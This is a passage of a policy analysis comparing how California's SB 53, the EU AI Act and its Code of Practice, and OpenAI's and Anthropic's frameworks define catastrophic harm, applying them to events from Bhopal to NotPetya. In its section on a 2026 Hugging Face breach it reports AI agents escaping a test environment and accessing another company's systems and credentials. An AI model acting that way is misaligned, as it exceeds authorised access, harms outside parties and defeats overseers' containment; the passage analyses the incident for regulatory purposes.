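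The main objection is that harm can be just as great when it is spread over many events. Road accidents kill far more people than air crashes, and a safety law that covered only crashes with more than 50 victims would miss most of the deaths. The committee's September analysis describes a category of risk from widespread reliance on AI, including labour market disruption and failures that spread through many organizations at once. It notes that some AI harms, such as job losses and privacy violations, have already occurred. SB 53 covers very little of this. Kasirzadeh's concern about disasters to which several models each contribute a little also applies here.

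The objection is stronger against the planning duties than against incident reports. A regulator would struggle to use a report that fraud in general had risen. But a developer deciding on safeguards can estimate how much fraud its model would add over a year, and it makes little difference to the victims whether their losses come from one incident or 400,000.

Restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct" would cover the clearest cases, including the fraud against pensioners and a six-month campaign by one model against 100 firms. The boundaries would be less certain, because a company's critics might call all the harmful uses of a popular chatbot one course of conduct. That uncertainty matters much less in a law that mostly requires companies to assess a risk and describe how they manage it than in a law that banned releases, where it would be a serious problem.

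The change would still not cover the rise in cybercrime by unrelated gangs, because the gangs share no scheme. Governments would have to measure that harm through crime statistics and victim surveys, then estimate how much of it AI caused.

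## Systemic risk and serious incidents in the European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, addresses severe harm through two definitions. "Systemic risk" determines what developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce before anything goes wrong, and "serious incident" determines what they must report afterwards. One death is enough for a serious incident, but the Act sets no threshold for deaths or financial loss in its definition of systemic risk.

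### The Act's definition of systemic risk

The Act uses "risk" in the same sense as safety engineers. Its definition of systemic risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has three conditions:

1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. These are abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
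3. The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model.

"Significant" helps set the threshold for harm in the Act, as "more than 50" does in SB 53, but it is not among the 68 terms that Article 3 defines. The examples in the Act's preamble vary widely in scale. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* includes major accidents, effects on democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". A single casualty threshold could hardly cover both a chemical accident and a false news story.

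According to the recital, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its abilities. For example, if a model with 300 million users gave dangerous medical advice to one user in 10,000, it would endanger 30,000 people, each in a separate conversation. The Act doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a developer could count these cases together.

The second condition, a significant impact on the market, is hard to apply to harms that have little to do with trade. An attack that killed 300 people in one European city would clearly affect public safety. The more natural reading is that a grave enough effect on safety is itself a significant impact on the market, though someone could dispute this. If the attack happened on another continent and changed nothing in Europe, the definition might not cover it. This probably matters little in practice, because a model that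 could help with that attack could also help with one in Europe.

The risks that meet the first condition change as the technology improves. Suppose only the best models of 2025 could help a novice make a certain poison, but by 2028 cheap, outdated models could too. Under a literal reading of the condition, the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced abilities, even though the poison would kill as many people as before.

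The Act decides which models are covered partly by an exact figure. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the legal text in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the European rules can cover smaller models. But it measures only the computation used in training and doesn't define how much harm is too much.

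### What the Code of Practice uses instead of a figure

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers more detailed help with the definition and describes how to assess and manage systemic risks. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues were among the independent experts whom the European Commission, the Union's executive, appointed to lead the drafting, and they published the final Safety and Security chapter on 10 July 2025. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, but following it does not prove compliance.

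Companies that sign the Code must always assess four "specified" risks:

| Specified risk | What the Code covers | Wording on scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to obtain or much more harmful | No minimum |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No minimum |
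| Cyber offence | Enabling sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | "Large-scale" |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" |

Because there is no minimum scale of harm for weapons, a signatory would have to assess the risk if a model made it much easier to release a poison gas in a railway carriage with 30 passengers, without first having to settle whether 30 deaths were enough. The signatory considers the size of the harm later, when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

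Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start from five broad types, which repeat the Act's list from public health to society as a whole, and check each candidate against the three conditions in the Act. They then consider six further characteristics:

- The risk grows with a model's abilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- The harm can happen faster than people can respond.
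- It can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- It is very hard or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

These characteristics are useful signs of severity, although none of them measures the number of victims, because a harm that spreads quickly, sets off others and cannot be undone will often end up large. But a harm's size does not determine whether it can be reversed. If a faulty billing system overcharged 30 million customers by €100 each, refunds could reverse most of the €3 billion loss. If a model erased the only copy of a village's records, the loss would be small but permanent. The Code does not specify how many of the six characteristics a risk needs, or how to weigh one against another.

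For each risk, signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm. They may use numbers, words or a mixture. One of the Code's examples is a rating such as "moderate" or "critical". Another is a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. The Code comes closest to giving a severity figure in a third example, a matrix with "X-Y EUR damage" on one side, where X and Y stand for amounts that the company would fill in.

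The company then compares its estimates with criteria it has written itself. For each specified risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In every case, it must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate a model or safeguards that users get around.

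Signatories to the European Code commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria that each company chooses. California's threshold is exact, but the duties attached to it are mostly planning and disclosure.

The Code does use figures elsewhere. It requires signatories to protect their models from theft, and describes one kind of thief as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These numbers are approximate, and a critic could call them arbitrary, but they give a security team a much clearer idea of what to prepare for than "a capable attacker" would. A rough figure for harm could have helped risk assessors in the same way.

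### The comparable scale that disappeared

The drafters considered grading risks by severity from the start. The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in November 2024, asked what cybersecurity standards should apply at different "tiers of severity", according to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

The second draft came closer to a shared scale. It asked signatories to define, for every systemic risk, a tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, at least without safeguards. Where possible, they were to define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". In choosing tiers, they would follow guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, including any on how much risk is unacceptable.

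The second draft's rules for identifying, analysing and ranking risks contained no casualty or financial threshold. Its numbers were proposed targets for a company's procedures. For example, all identified risks should have an unacceptable tier, and 80 per cent of the evaluations used for the highest tier should be state of the art. A company could have met both targets whether it set its unacceptable tier at 50 deaths or 50,000.

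By March 2025 the drafters had dropped these targets. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) told readers not to expect any in the final text. They kept the duty to analyse severity and probability, and set out the principle of stricter requirements for "uncertain risks of severe harm".

The final chapter does not require a comparable scale. The second draft would have let a company define a tier by expected harm or by a harmful scenario, but the final chapter requires the company to define it by a model's abilities and makes an estimate of the risk optional. Abilities are easier to test, but defining tiers this way makes it harder to see how much harm a company had in mind. For example, OpenAI's two frameworks use almost the same tiers with very different severity thresholds.

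The drafters may have decided that a common scale was premature. No accepted one existed, and the final text describes risk management for these models as "an evolving challenge". The AI Office had also suggested in the second draft that parts of the list of systemic risks might fit better in its own guidelines, because all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, must interpret "systemic risk" the same way. The same reasoning arguably applies to severity, so companies should also agree on how bad a systemic harm has to be.

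### When one death is a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident has a much lower threshold. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

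Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code turns this into deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
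| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The time limit for the first report starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. Signatories also agree to watch for incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories and incident databases. After the first report, they must send updates at least every four weeks until they have dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

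The deadlines depend on the kind of harm and almost never on the amount. A company has 10 days to report deaths, whether one person died or 5,000. It has only two days to report permanent damage to a power station, even if nobody was hurt. The amount matters only because injuries and damage must be "serious", which excludes minor ones.

The order probably reflects the authorities' need to hear first about events that may still be spreading. Someone who has broken into one electricity company may be inside several others, and a warning on the second day could protect those companies. The order is unlikely to be a ranking of how bad the harms are, since few people would say that a damaged power station is worse than a death.

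This explanation does not fit every case. If a terrorist used a model's advice to release a contagious disease and someone died, the developer would have up to 10 days to report it, five times as long as for the power station. A few days matter in an outbreak, and the duty to avoid undue delay should lead a responsible company to report much sooner than the formal deadline.

The word "irreversible" also leads to odd reporting deadlines. Suppose a model managing an electricity grid makes an error that blacks out a region for three days before engineers restore power. The disruption is serious but arguably reversible, so the two-day deadline may not apply. The developer would then have 10 days to report it if someone had died, or 15 if the blackout had only seriously damaged property. The developer would have to report a deliberate cyberattack with the same effect within five days.

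Once the reporting period has begun, the Code calls for more staff and more detailed reports when an incident is more severe. Basing these later duties on the size of the incident is sensible because a developer will often know within hours that somebody has died but may need weeks to learn how many.

The low threshold covers events that the American laws leave out. A signatory would have five days to report the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt, while SB 53 might not require a report. The phrase "directly or indirectly" also sets a looser causal test than California's "materially contribute". A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot could qualify if the conversations helped cause it.

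There is less official guidance on applying the definition to models than to some other AI products. In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents (European Commission, 2025). The law firm Freshfields points out that the draft covers only "high-risk" AI systems, which are products used in sensitive areas, and does not address the separate reporting duty for the most capable models.

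A serious incident, even a single death, can also lead a company to reassess a systemic risk that could affect thousands of people. A signatory to the Code must update its report on a model when it has reason to think its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds, and the Code lists serious incidents and near misses among the possible reasons.

### Elections and fundamental rights

The case for defining severity in words is strongest for harms that cause no deaths or property damage. Suppose a political group uses a model to run thousands of fake online personas, which befriend voters over several weeks and persuade enough of them to change the result of a national election. SB 53 would not count this as catastrophic, because nobody died and no property was lost. OpenAI's definition of severe harm would cover it only if it also caused enormous economic damage.

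The Code would require the developer to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which it describes partly in terms of the potential to undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. Signatories therefore do not have to decide whether a stolen election has a significant impact on the Union market.

Manipulation is a specified risk, so a signatory has to set measurable tiers for it, even though its harm is hard to measure. Evaluators could test how often a model changes people's minds in conversation, and the company could set a tier at, say, twice the success rate of an experienced campaigner. This would measure persuasive ability rather than the resulting harm. A company can estimate how many people a poison might kill, but there is no agreed unit for the harm manipulation causes, so the company would have to decide for itself whether changing 10,000 votes was "moderate" or "critical".

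Developers are still at an early stage in defining the measurable risk tiers that the EU's rules call for. OpenAI's approach to manipulation, for example, is exploratory and hard to reconcile with measurable tiers, though the company may give the AI Office more detail than it publishes.

The Code is less strict about other fundamental rights. The second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination", which could occur, for example, when many employers use hiring tools built on the same biased model. The final list of four mandatory risks omits it. Discrimination and privacy remain among the examples that signatories should consider when they look for further risks, but a signatory may conclude that neither is a systemic risk for its model.

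The digital rights organisation CDT had objected to this approach during the drafting. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the drafters considered only risks that come strictly from high-impact capabilities, and so left out rights that the Act itself recognises. It also criticised the drafters for moving privacy to an optional category, although the International AI Safety Report had named privacy as a systemic risk. Academic work also covers more risks than the Code's list. The literature review *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) found 13 categories of systemic risk, but it recorded what researchers had discussed without judging how plausible each risk was.

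The drafters could reply that they were following the Act, which limits systemic risk to what is "specific to" the most advanced abilities. A hiring tool does not need an advanced model to discriminate. If a crude model from several years ago would reject the same women, the risk does not come from high-impact capabilities. This is a fair reading of the first condition, and it means the definition can exclude a harm because of its source, however large the harm is.

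CDT's objection still has force because the Act also mentions reach. A bias may be old, but only a very capable model is likely to end up in the hiring software of half the employers in Europe. On this view, the harm does depend on the model's abilities, because they are the reason so many companies chose it. The Code allows a careful signatory to accept this argument and assess discrimination as a systemic risk, but does not require it.

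A signatory may therefore have to report a kind of harm that it did not plan for. A breach of the obligations that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, and the signatory must report it within 15 days if its model was involved. But the same company may have decided before release that discrimination was not a systemic risk and so needed no tiers or safeguards under the Code. Other European laws on discrimination and personal data would still apply.

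Harms of this kind can sometimes be quantified without counting deaths or money. The Act defines a "widespread infringement" partly by the number of member states involved. One version of the definition requires the same operator to break the law in at least three member states at the same time, in a way that harms people's collective interests. The other requires harm to residents of at least two member states besides the one where the breach began or the company is based. These thresholds are exact but crude, since neither would cover a breach that harmed 10 million people in a single country.

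### Each developer's own scale

The Code describes harm in words rather than figures, so one procedure can cover both a stolen election and a nerve gas attack. This also avoids Kasirzadeh's objection to arbitrary figures and allows harm that builds up slowly to count. However, each developer decides how much harm its own words stand for.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But it sees a safeguard in requiring companies to write down their criteria in advance, so that they cannot quietly become more tolerant when a valuable model is ready for release. The Code strengthens this safeguard by requiring signatories to record how and why they change their frameworks.

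Writing criteria in advance limits how far a company can shift its own criteria, but it does not make them consistent with another company's. One developer might use "moderate" for an attack that kills up to 100 people, and another for an attack that kills up to 5,000. Both could report a "moderate" and "unlikely" risk from chemical weapons in a format that the Code recommends. Common templates still allow such differences. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the Safety and Security chapter, with example wording and placeholder sections, but a company that adopts it still has to choose its own standards.

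The AI Office is better placed than the public to notice such differences. Signatories must give it their full frameworks. They must also give it their reports on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it. The public gets summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. But the AI Office can compare two companies' ratings only if both have defined them, which the Code does not expressly require.

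Because developers must justify their criteria for accepting risk, the AI Office can reasonably ask how much harm a term like "moderate" includes. A developer can hardly show that a "moderate" risk is acceptable without explaining this. It could measure harm in deaths for weapons, in euros for cyberattacks, and in the number of voters or job applicants affected where neither unit fits.

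## The same events measured against each definition

The table below applies five of the definitions to seven real events to show where they disagree. Only the last event involved AI, so the table compares only the amount of harm, as if a model had contributed to each event in whatever way each definition requires, and regardless of where the event happened. The European column uses "serious incident" because the AI Act sets no amount of harm for systemic risk. The OpenAI column uses the lowest thresholds the company's wording allows, 1,000 casualties or $100 billion.

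| Event | Approximate harm | OpenAI, 2025 | SB 53 | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2026 | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Several thousand deaths, hundreds of thousands of injuries | Met | Met | Met | Undecidable | Met |
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 13 deaths, about 50 severe poisonings, more than 5,000 people seeking treatment | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
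| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths, 17 other infections, costs of $300 million to over $1 billion | Not met | Undecidable | Not met | Not met | Met |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No confirmed deaths, $10 billion in losses | Not met | Undecidable | Not met | Not met | Met |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | 7 million reported deaths, trillions of dollars in losses | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | No confirmed deaths, $3 billion in costs, data on 190 million people | Not met | Undecidable | Not met | Not met | Met |
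| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | No injuries, limited losses | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Undecidable |

The loss figures are rough. The White House produced the estimate for NotPetya, and the figure for Change Healthcare comes from its parent company, UnitedHealth. The COVID-19 figure covers only deaths that governments reported to the World Health Organization, which believes the true number is much higher. Errors in these figures could easily change California's column but would hardly affect OpenAI's, because every event that falls short of OpenAI's threshold does so by a factor of at least ten.

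### Deaths and injuries

In March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo underground trains. The attack killed 13 people and severely poisoned about 50. That total of about 63 exceeds the 51 deaths or serious injuries needed to meet California's threshold.

The margin is narrow, and it depends on the word "serious", which SB 53 doesn't define. If a court counted only patients in critical condition, of whom there were fewer than 20, the total would be about 30 and the attack would fall short of the threshold. A court would more likely read the word more broadly. California's workplace safety law, for example, treats an injury as serious if it requires a hospital stay for more than observation or tests. On that reading, the attack would probably exceed it comfortably.

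OpenAI's definition depends on a similar word, "grave". It requires thousands of deaths or "grave" injuries. More than 5,000 people sought treatment after the attack, but most had mild symptoms or none. Deaths and grave injuries totaled 63, about a sixteenth of 1,000.

The Bhopal leak, in which a pesticide plant in India released toxic gas over a city, is the only event in the table for which Anthropic's two definitions give different results. It killed thousands of people, so it matches the 2023 example. Whether it meets the 2026 wording is unclear, as it would be for any disaster that kills thousands in one city without disrupting life elsewhere.

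COVID-19 meets all five definitions. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy lists the pandemic among "past catastrophes", so it would be strange to read the footnote in the same document as excluding it, though one could argue about whether it "fundamentally" destabilized global systems, since governments and banks kept working. A pandemic that began with one release of a pathogen would also meet California's single-incident rule, which doesn't require the deaths to occur at the same time.

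### Damage in dollars

The three undecidable cells in California's column all depend on money.

The anthrax letters probably fall short of SB 53's definition. They infected 22 people, so they could meet it only through property damage. The spores made postal facilities and a Senate office building unusable for months or years. The cost of cleaning these buildings is a natural measure of the damage to them, and estimates put it at around $300 million. The FBI put total damage at more than $1 billion, but a court would have to decide how much of that was damage to property. The attacker also posted the letters in two batches about three weeks apart, which a court might treat as two incidents.

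NotPetya probably meets the threshold. This worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, permanently scrambled the data on the machines it reached. The attackers released it in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world within hours. It had hundreds of victims, but it makes more sense to count it as one incident because the attackers released a single program once and didn't have to choose each target.

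SB 53 would then require just over a tenth of the $10 billion to be damage to property. Destroyed data should qualify as intangible property. Much of the rest was lost business, such as ships that could not unload and medicines that factories could not make. NotPetya would probably still count even if a court excluded all of this lost business.

The Change Healthcare attack is harder to classify. In February 2024, criminals broke into a company that processes a large share of American medical payments, stole its data and locked its systems. The attack was clearly a single incident, and it cost the company's owner, UnitedHealth, three times the threshold in California's SB 53. But that total included responding to the attack and lost business, as well as repairing damaged systems. The most obvious loss of property was a ransom of about $22 million, roughly a fiftieth of the threshold.

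The answer might therefore depend on the stolen data. The criminals took records on about 190 million people. If those records are property, and copying them is a "loss" even though the company still has the originals, the loss would exceed $1 billion if each person's records were worth $5.30. However, lawyers usually treat a data breach as a violation of privacy, not a loss of property, and there is no agreed price for a medical record.

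The European definition sets no monetary minimum. NotPetya and the ransomware attack both did serious harm to property by any ordinary understanding, so a provider whose model had contributed to either attack would not need to add up the losses before deciding whether to report it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public model or dataset. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and hired outside investigators.

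All this must have cost far less than $1 billion. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk, among other events, so the official's answer implies that the breach was not catastrophic under the act.

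Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. The breach caused limited monetary harm and no physical injury, so they thought it could be reportable only under the category for deception. They considered the required increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to establish, because the breach was so far from mass injury or enormous property damage.

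Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 requires officials to know how dangerous an incident was before they receive the report describing it. Their objection shows the weakness of measuring an event only by its consequences, since a system that breaks into another company without instructions might do very little damage the first time and a great deal the next. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach. A spokesperson for the emergency office replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" reportable. That aim is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but this breach was not an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

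The breach probably falls short of the EU AI Act's definition. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the organization's AI incident monitor, classifies it as a disruption of critical infrastructure, but the explanation is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. The Act also requires the disruption to be serious and irreversible, and Hugging Face was able to rebuild its machines. The breach could also meet the definition if it violated the obligations that protect personal data. Hugging Face had not finished checking whether the intruder reached customer or partner data when it published its account, though the OECD entry reports that no customer data was stolen. The breach fits more easily into the category of serious cybersecurity breaches that the Code of Practice adds.

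### Which events divide the definitions

The definitions agree on the most harmful events. A pandemic that kills millions, for example, is catastrophic or severe under all of them. They also nearly agree on the Hugging Face breach. They differ on events that kill between one person and several thousand, or that cost between a few hundred million dollars and $100 billion.

Most of the attacks in the table fall in that range. The sarin attack and the anthrax letters are among the best-known non-state attacks with chemical and biological weapons, and neither comes close to the thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework or Anthropic's 2023 policy. Those thresholds can still be reasonable, because both companies were worried about AI making attacks much worse than earlier ones, and past attackers often failed because they lacked skills that a model might supply. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin was impure, and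 its members spread it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas. Purer sarin and a better way of spreading it could have killed far more people.

The definitions disagree at least as much about the chemical and biological events as about the cyber events. All three company definitions exclude all three cyber events, while the European definition includes two. The number of definitions met varies more among the chemical and biological events. The anthrax letters clearly meet one definition, the sarin attack two, Bhopal four and COVID-19 all five.

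Cyberattacks make California's definition harder to apply. Investigators can usually count the dead, but they have to estimate the cost of an attack by combining ruined equipment, lost sales, staff time and new security. The anthrax letters raise the same difficulty, so it comes from the dollar threshold and isn't specific to cyberattacks. Seven chosen events can't establish how often the difficulty would arise, but it should be more common with cyberattacks because they will usually have to qualify through their financial cost.

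A biological event has already exceeded OpenAI's threshold for severe harm by a factor of thousands, while NotPetya, often described as the most costly cyberattack in history, reached about a tenth of it. OpenAI is therefore predicting something unprecedented when it says that a model could cause severe harm through cyberattacks. NotPetya would be a borderline case under the Frontier Model Forum's "tens of billions of dollars".

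### Dollars per casualty

When a definition sets one threshold in casualties and another in dollars, dividing the dollar threshold by the casualty threshold gives the amount of damage it implies is equivalent to one casualty.

In SB 53, the dollar threshold divided by the casualty threshold is $1 billion ÷ 50, or $20 million per person. OpenAI's definition uses "hundreds of billions" of dollars and "thousands" of people. At their lowest, these give $100 billion ÷ 1,000, or $100 million per person. The result is the same if both plurals mean at least two, since $200 billion ÷ 2,000 is also $100 million. Anthropic's 2023 examples use the same magnitudes as OpenAI's definition. Anthropic's 2026 definition and the European one contain no figures, so this ratio can't be calculated for them.

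These can be compared with the "value of a statistical life", which American regulators use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It is the sum they treat as worth spending to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year.

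The number reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

| Text | Casualties | Damage | Damage per casualty | Compared with $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, early July 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | 0.7 times |
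| SB 53, as enacted | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,000 (deaths only) | $100 billion | $100 million | 7 times |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 1,000 | $100 billion | $100 million | 7 times |

California's ratio is surprisingly close to the official value, and the amendment that halved the casualty threshold moved it from below that value to above it. The official value will probably overtake it again, because the US Department of Transportation adjusts its figure for prices and real incomes, while the amounts in SB 53 are fixed. The Department's figure has risen by about 3.5 per cent a year from $9.1 million for 2012, and at that rate it will pass California's $20 million in about 2035.

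The comparison is also imperfect because SB 53 and OpenAI count some injuries the same as deaths, while the official value does not. If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, regulators would value 51 serious injuries at about $72 million. Those injuries would meet California's definition, but $72 million of property damage would fall far short of it.

### An accident of round numbers

OpenAI's dollar and casualty figures don't show that it values a life at $100 million. OpenAI chose its dollar figure 16 months before it put any number on casualties, and California's legislators halved their casualty figure without changing the $1 billion. If either had been trying to keep a fixed ratio between dollars and lives, they would presumably have changed both figures together.

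OpenAI's ratio also depends heavily on how one reads its wording. "Thousands" could mean anything from 1,000 to 9,000, and "hundreds of billions" anything from $100 billion to $900 billion. Pairing the extremes gives a ratio as low as $11 million or as high as $900 million, so the wording alone doesn't establish whether OpenAI's figure is above or below the official value. The $100 million result depends on reading both expressions the same way, which is the natural approach, though OpenAI never had to choose a reading.

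A legislature might set the two thresholds for different reasons. It could choose the casualty figure to cover a successful poison attack and the dollar figure to exclude ordinary computer failures, without comparing deaths with money.

The ratio affects which events count, whether or not that was intended. Most deliberate biological attacks would qualify through their victims and most cyberattacks through their costs, so a high ratio makes it harder for cyberattacks to qualify. At the official value, 1,000 deaths correspond to $14.2 billion. OpenAI's definition therefore includes a biological attack that kills 1,000 people, but a cyberattack that kills nobody must do about seven times as much harm to qualify. Under SB 53, 51 deaths correspond to $724 million, so the thresholds for the two kinds of attack are much closer to equal.

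NotPetya caused $10 billion in losses, equivalent to about 700 deaths at the official value of a life. A biological attack that killed 700 people would be most of the way to OpenAI's lowest casualty threshold, but NotPetya's losses were only a tenth of the financial threshold.

There are good reasons to weigh deaths more heavily than the official value does. Companies can insure against financial losses and recover from them, but nobody can compensate the dead. The official value is also based on small risks spread over many people, and a society may reasonably want to pay more to avoid a disaster that kills a thousand at once. However, these reasons don't explain why the weight should be seven times the official value in one text and 1.4 times in another.

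The division between biological and cyber harm isn't complete, either. The five deaths from the anthrax letters correspond to $71 million, but cleaning the buildings cost at least four times as much. A cyberattack on hospitals can kill patients by delaying their treatment. Those deaths would count as casualties if they could be traced to the attack, but this will often be very difficult because the patients were already ill. Some deaths from cyberattacks will therefore be missing from the casualty count, and whether an attack meets a definition will depend more on the money threshold.

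Neither OpenAI's definition nor California's adds deaths and injuries to financial damage. Suppose an attack on a chemical plant kills 40 people, seriously injures nobody else, and destroys $900 million of property. If each death is counted at the official value, the total harm is about $1.5 billion, yet the attack meets neither of California's thresholds. A poisoning that killed 51 people and damaged no property would meet California's definition, although the total harm would be about half as large.

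## Whether assessments made under different definitions can be compared

Developers' descriptions of dangerous abilities agree much more closely than their severity thresholds do. A company's claim about what its model can do therefore often holds under another company's definition, but its claim that the risk is low usually doesn't.

### The shared threshold for biology

The best evidence that assessments are comparable concerns biological risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety reviewed the frameworks of six member companies and found that they use slight variations of the same core threshold. A model crosses it by giving people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help than other available resources in obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat. The table shows each company's version as of May 2025.

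| Company | Who receives the help | What the model helps them do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An attacker with few resources | Carry out scientific protocols that make a "mass casualty event" easier to cause | None in the threshold itself |
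| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Public research and tools |
| Microsoft | Someone with a technical education | Develop and deliver a known weapon | None in the threshold itself |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are especially close. Both concern people with basic technical training, and both compare the model with older resources. Anthropic reworded its threshold in 2026, but it still refers to people with a basic technical background. A model that could guide a biology graduate through growing and preparing a known pathogen would very probably cross both thresholds.

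The two thresholds differ in less common cases. A model that only helped someone spread a stolen pathogen could cross Anthropic's 2025 threshold, which includes deployment, but not OpenAI's, which covers creation. A model's help also looks slightly larger against OpenAI's 2021 baseline than against Anthropic's 2023 baseline. This difference matters little for 2026 models, which are far more capable than anything available in either year.

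A baseline that moves with the technology matters more when comparing assessments. The Frontier Model Forum warned that such a baseline could hide dangerous increases in absolute ability, though it thought that a baseline fixed to a particular year might become too inflexible.

The hardest word to compare is "significant", which some companies replace with "meaningful" or "material". Suppose a model raises novices' success rate in a laboratory exercise from 5 per cent to 15 per cent. One company could call this significant because the rate has tripled, and another could disagree because 85 per cent of the novices still fail. The Forum acknowledges that this subjectivity makes organizations harder to compare. A shared definition of severe harm would not solve the problem, because the companies disagree about how much help is significant, not about the number of deaths.

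Agreement is also weaker at the higher levels. The Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, such as one comparable to those in the top class used by the CDC, the American public health agency. That class includes anthrax as well as smallpox. Anthropic's higher threshold now requires consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Since anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, a new agent like it could meet OpenAI's description but fall well short of Anthropic's. Through these examples, the companies' capability thresholds also reflect their views on severity.

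The names of the levels are also unreliable for comparing assessments. In 2025, Microsoft rated a model Critical if it made developing and delivering a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person. OpenAI would probably have rated the same model High.

Even where frameworks set the same threshold, it measures danger only indirectly, because an attacker who has good instructions still needs a laboratory and materials. The Forum therefore recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or safeguards. Two companies can agree that a model has reached the threshold and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

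### How the threshold changes a probability

An exceedance probability is the chance that harm will be greater than a stated amount. A claim that catastrophic risk is low is a claim about this probability, so it depends on the developer's severity threshold.

Suppose a model creates a 1 per cent chance, over one year, of an incident that kills more than 50 people. Suppose also that the chance of more than *x* deaths falls as *x* to the power of minus *a*:

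P(more than *x* deaths) = 1% × (50 ÷ *x*)^*a*

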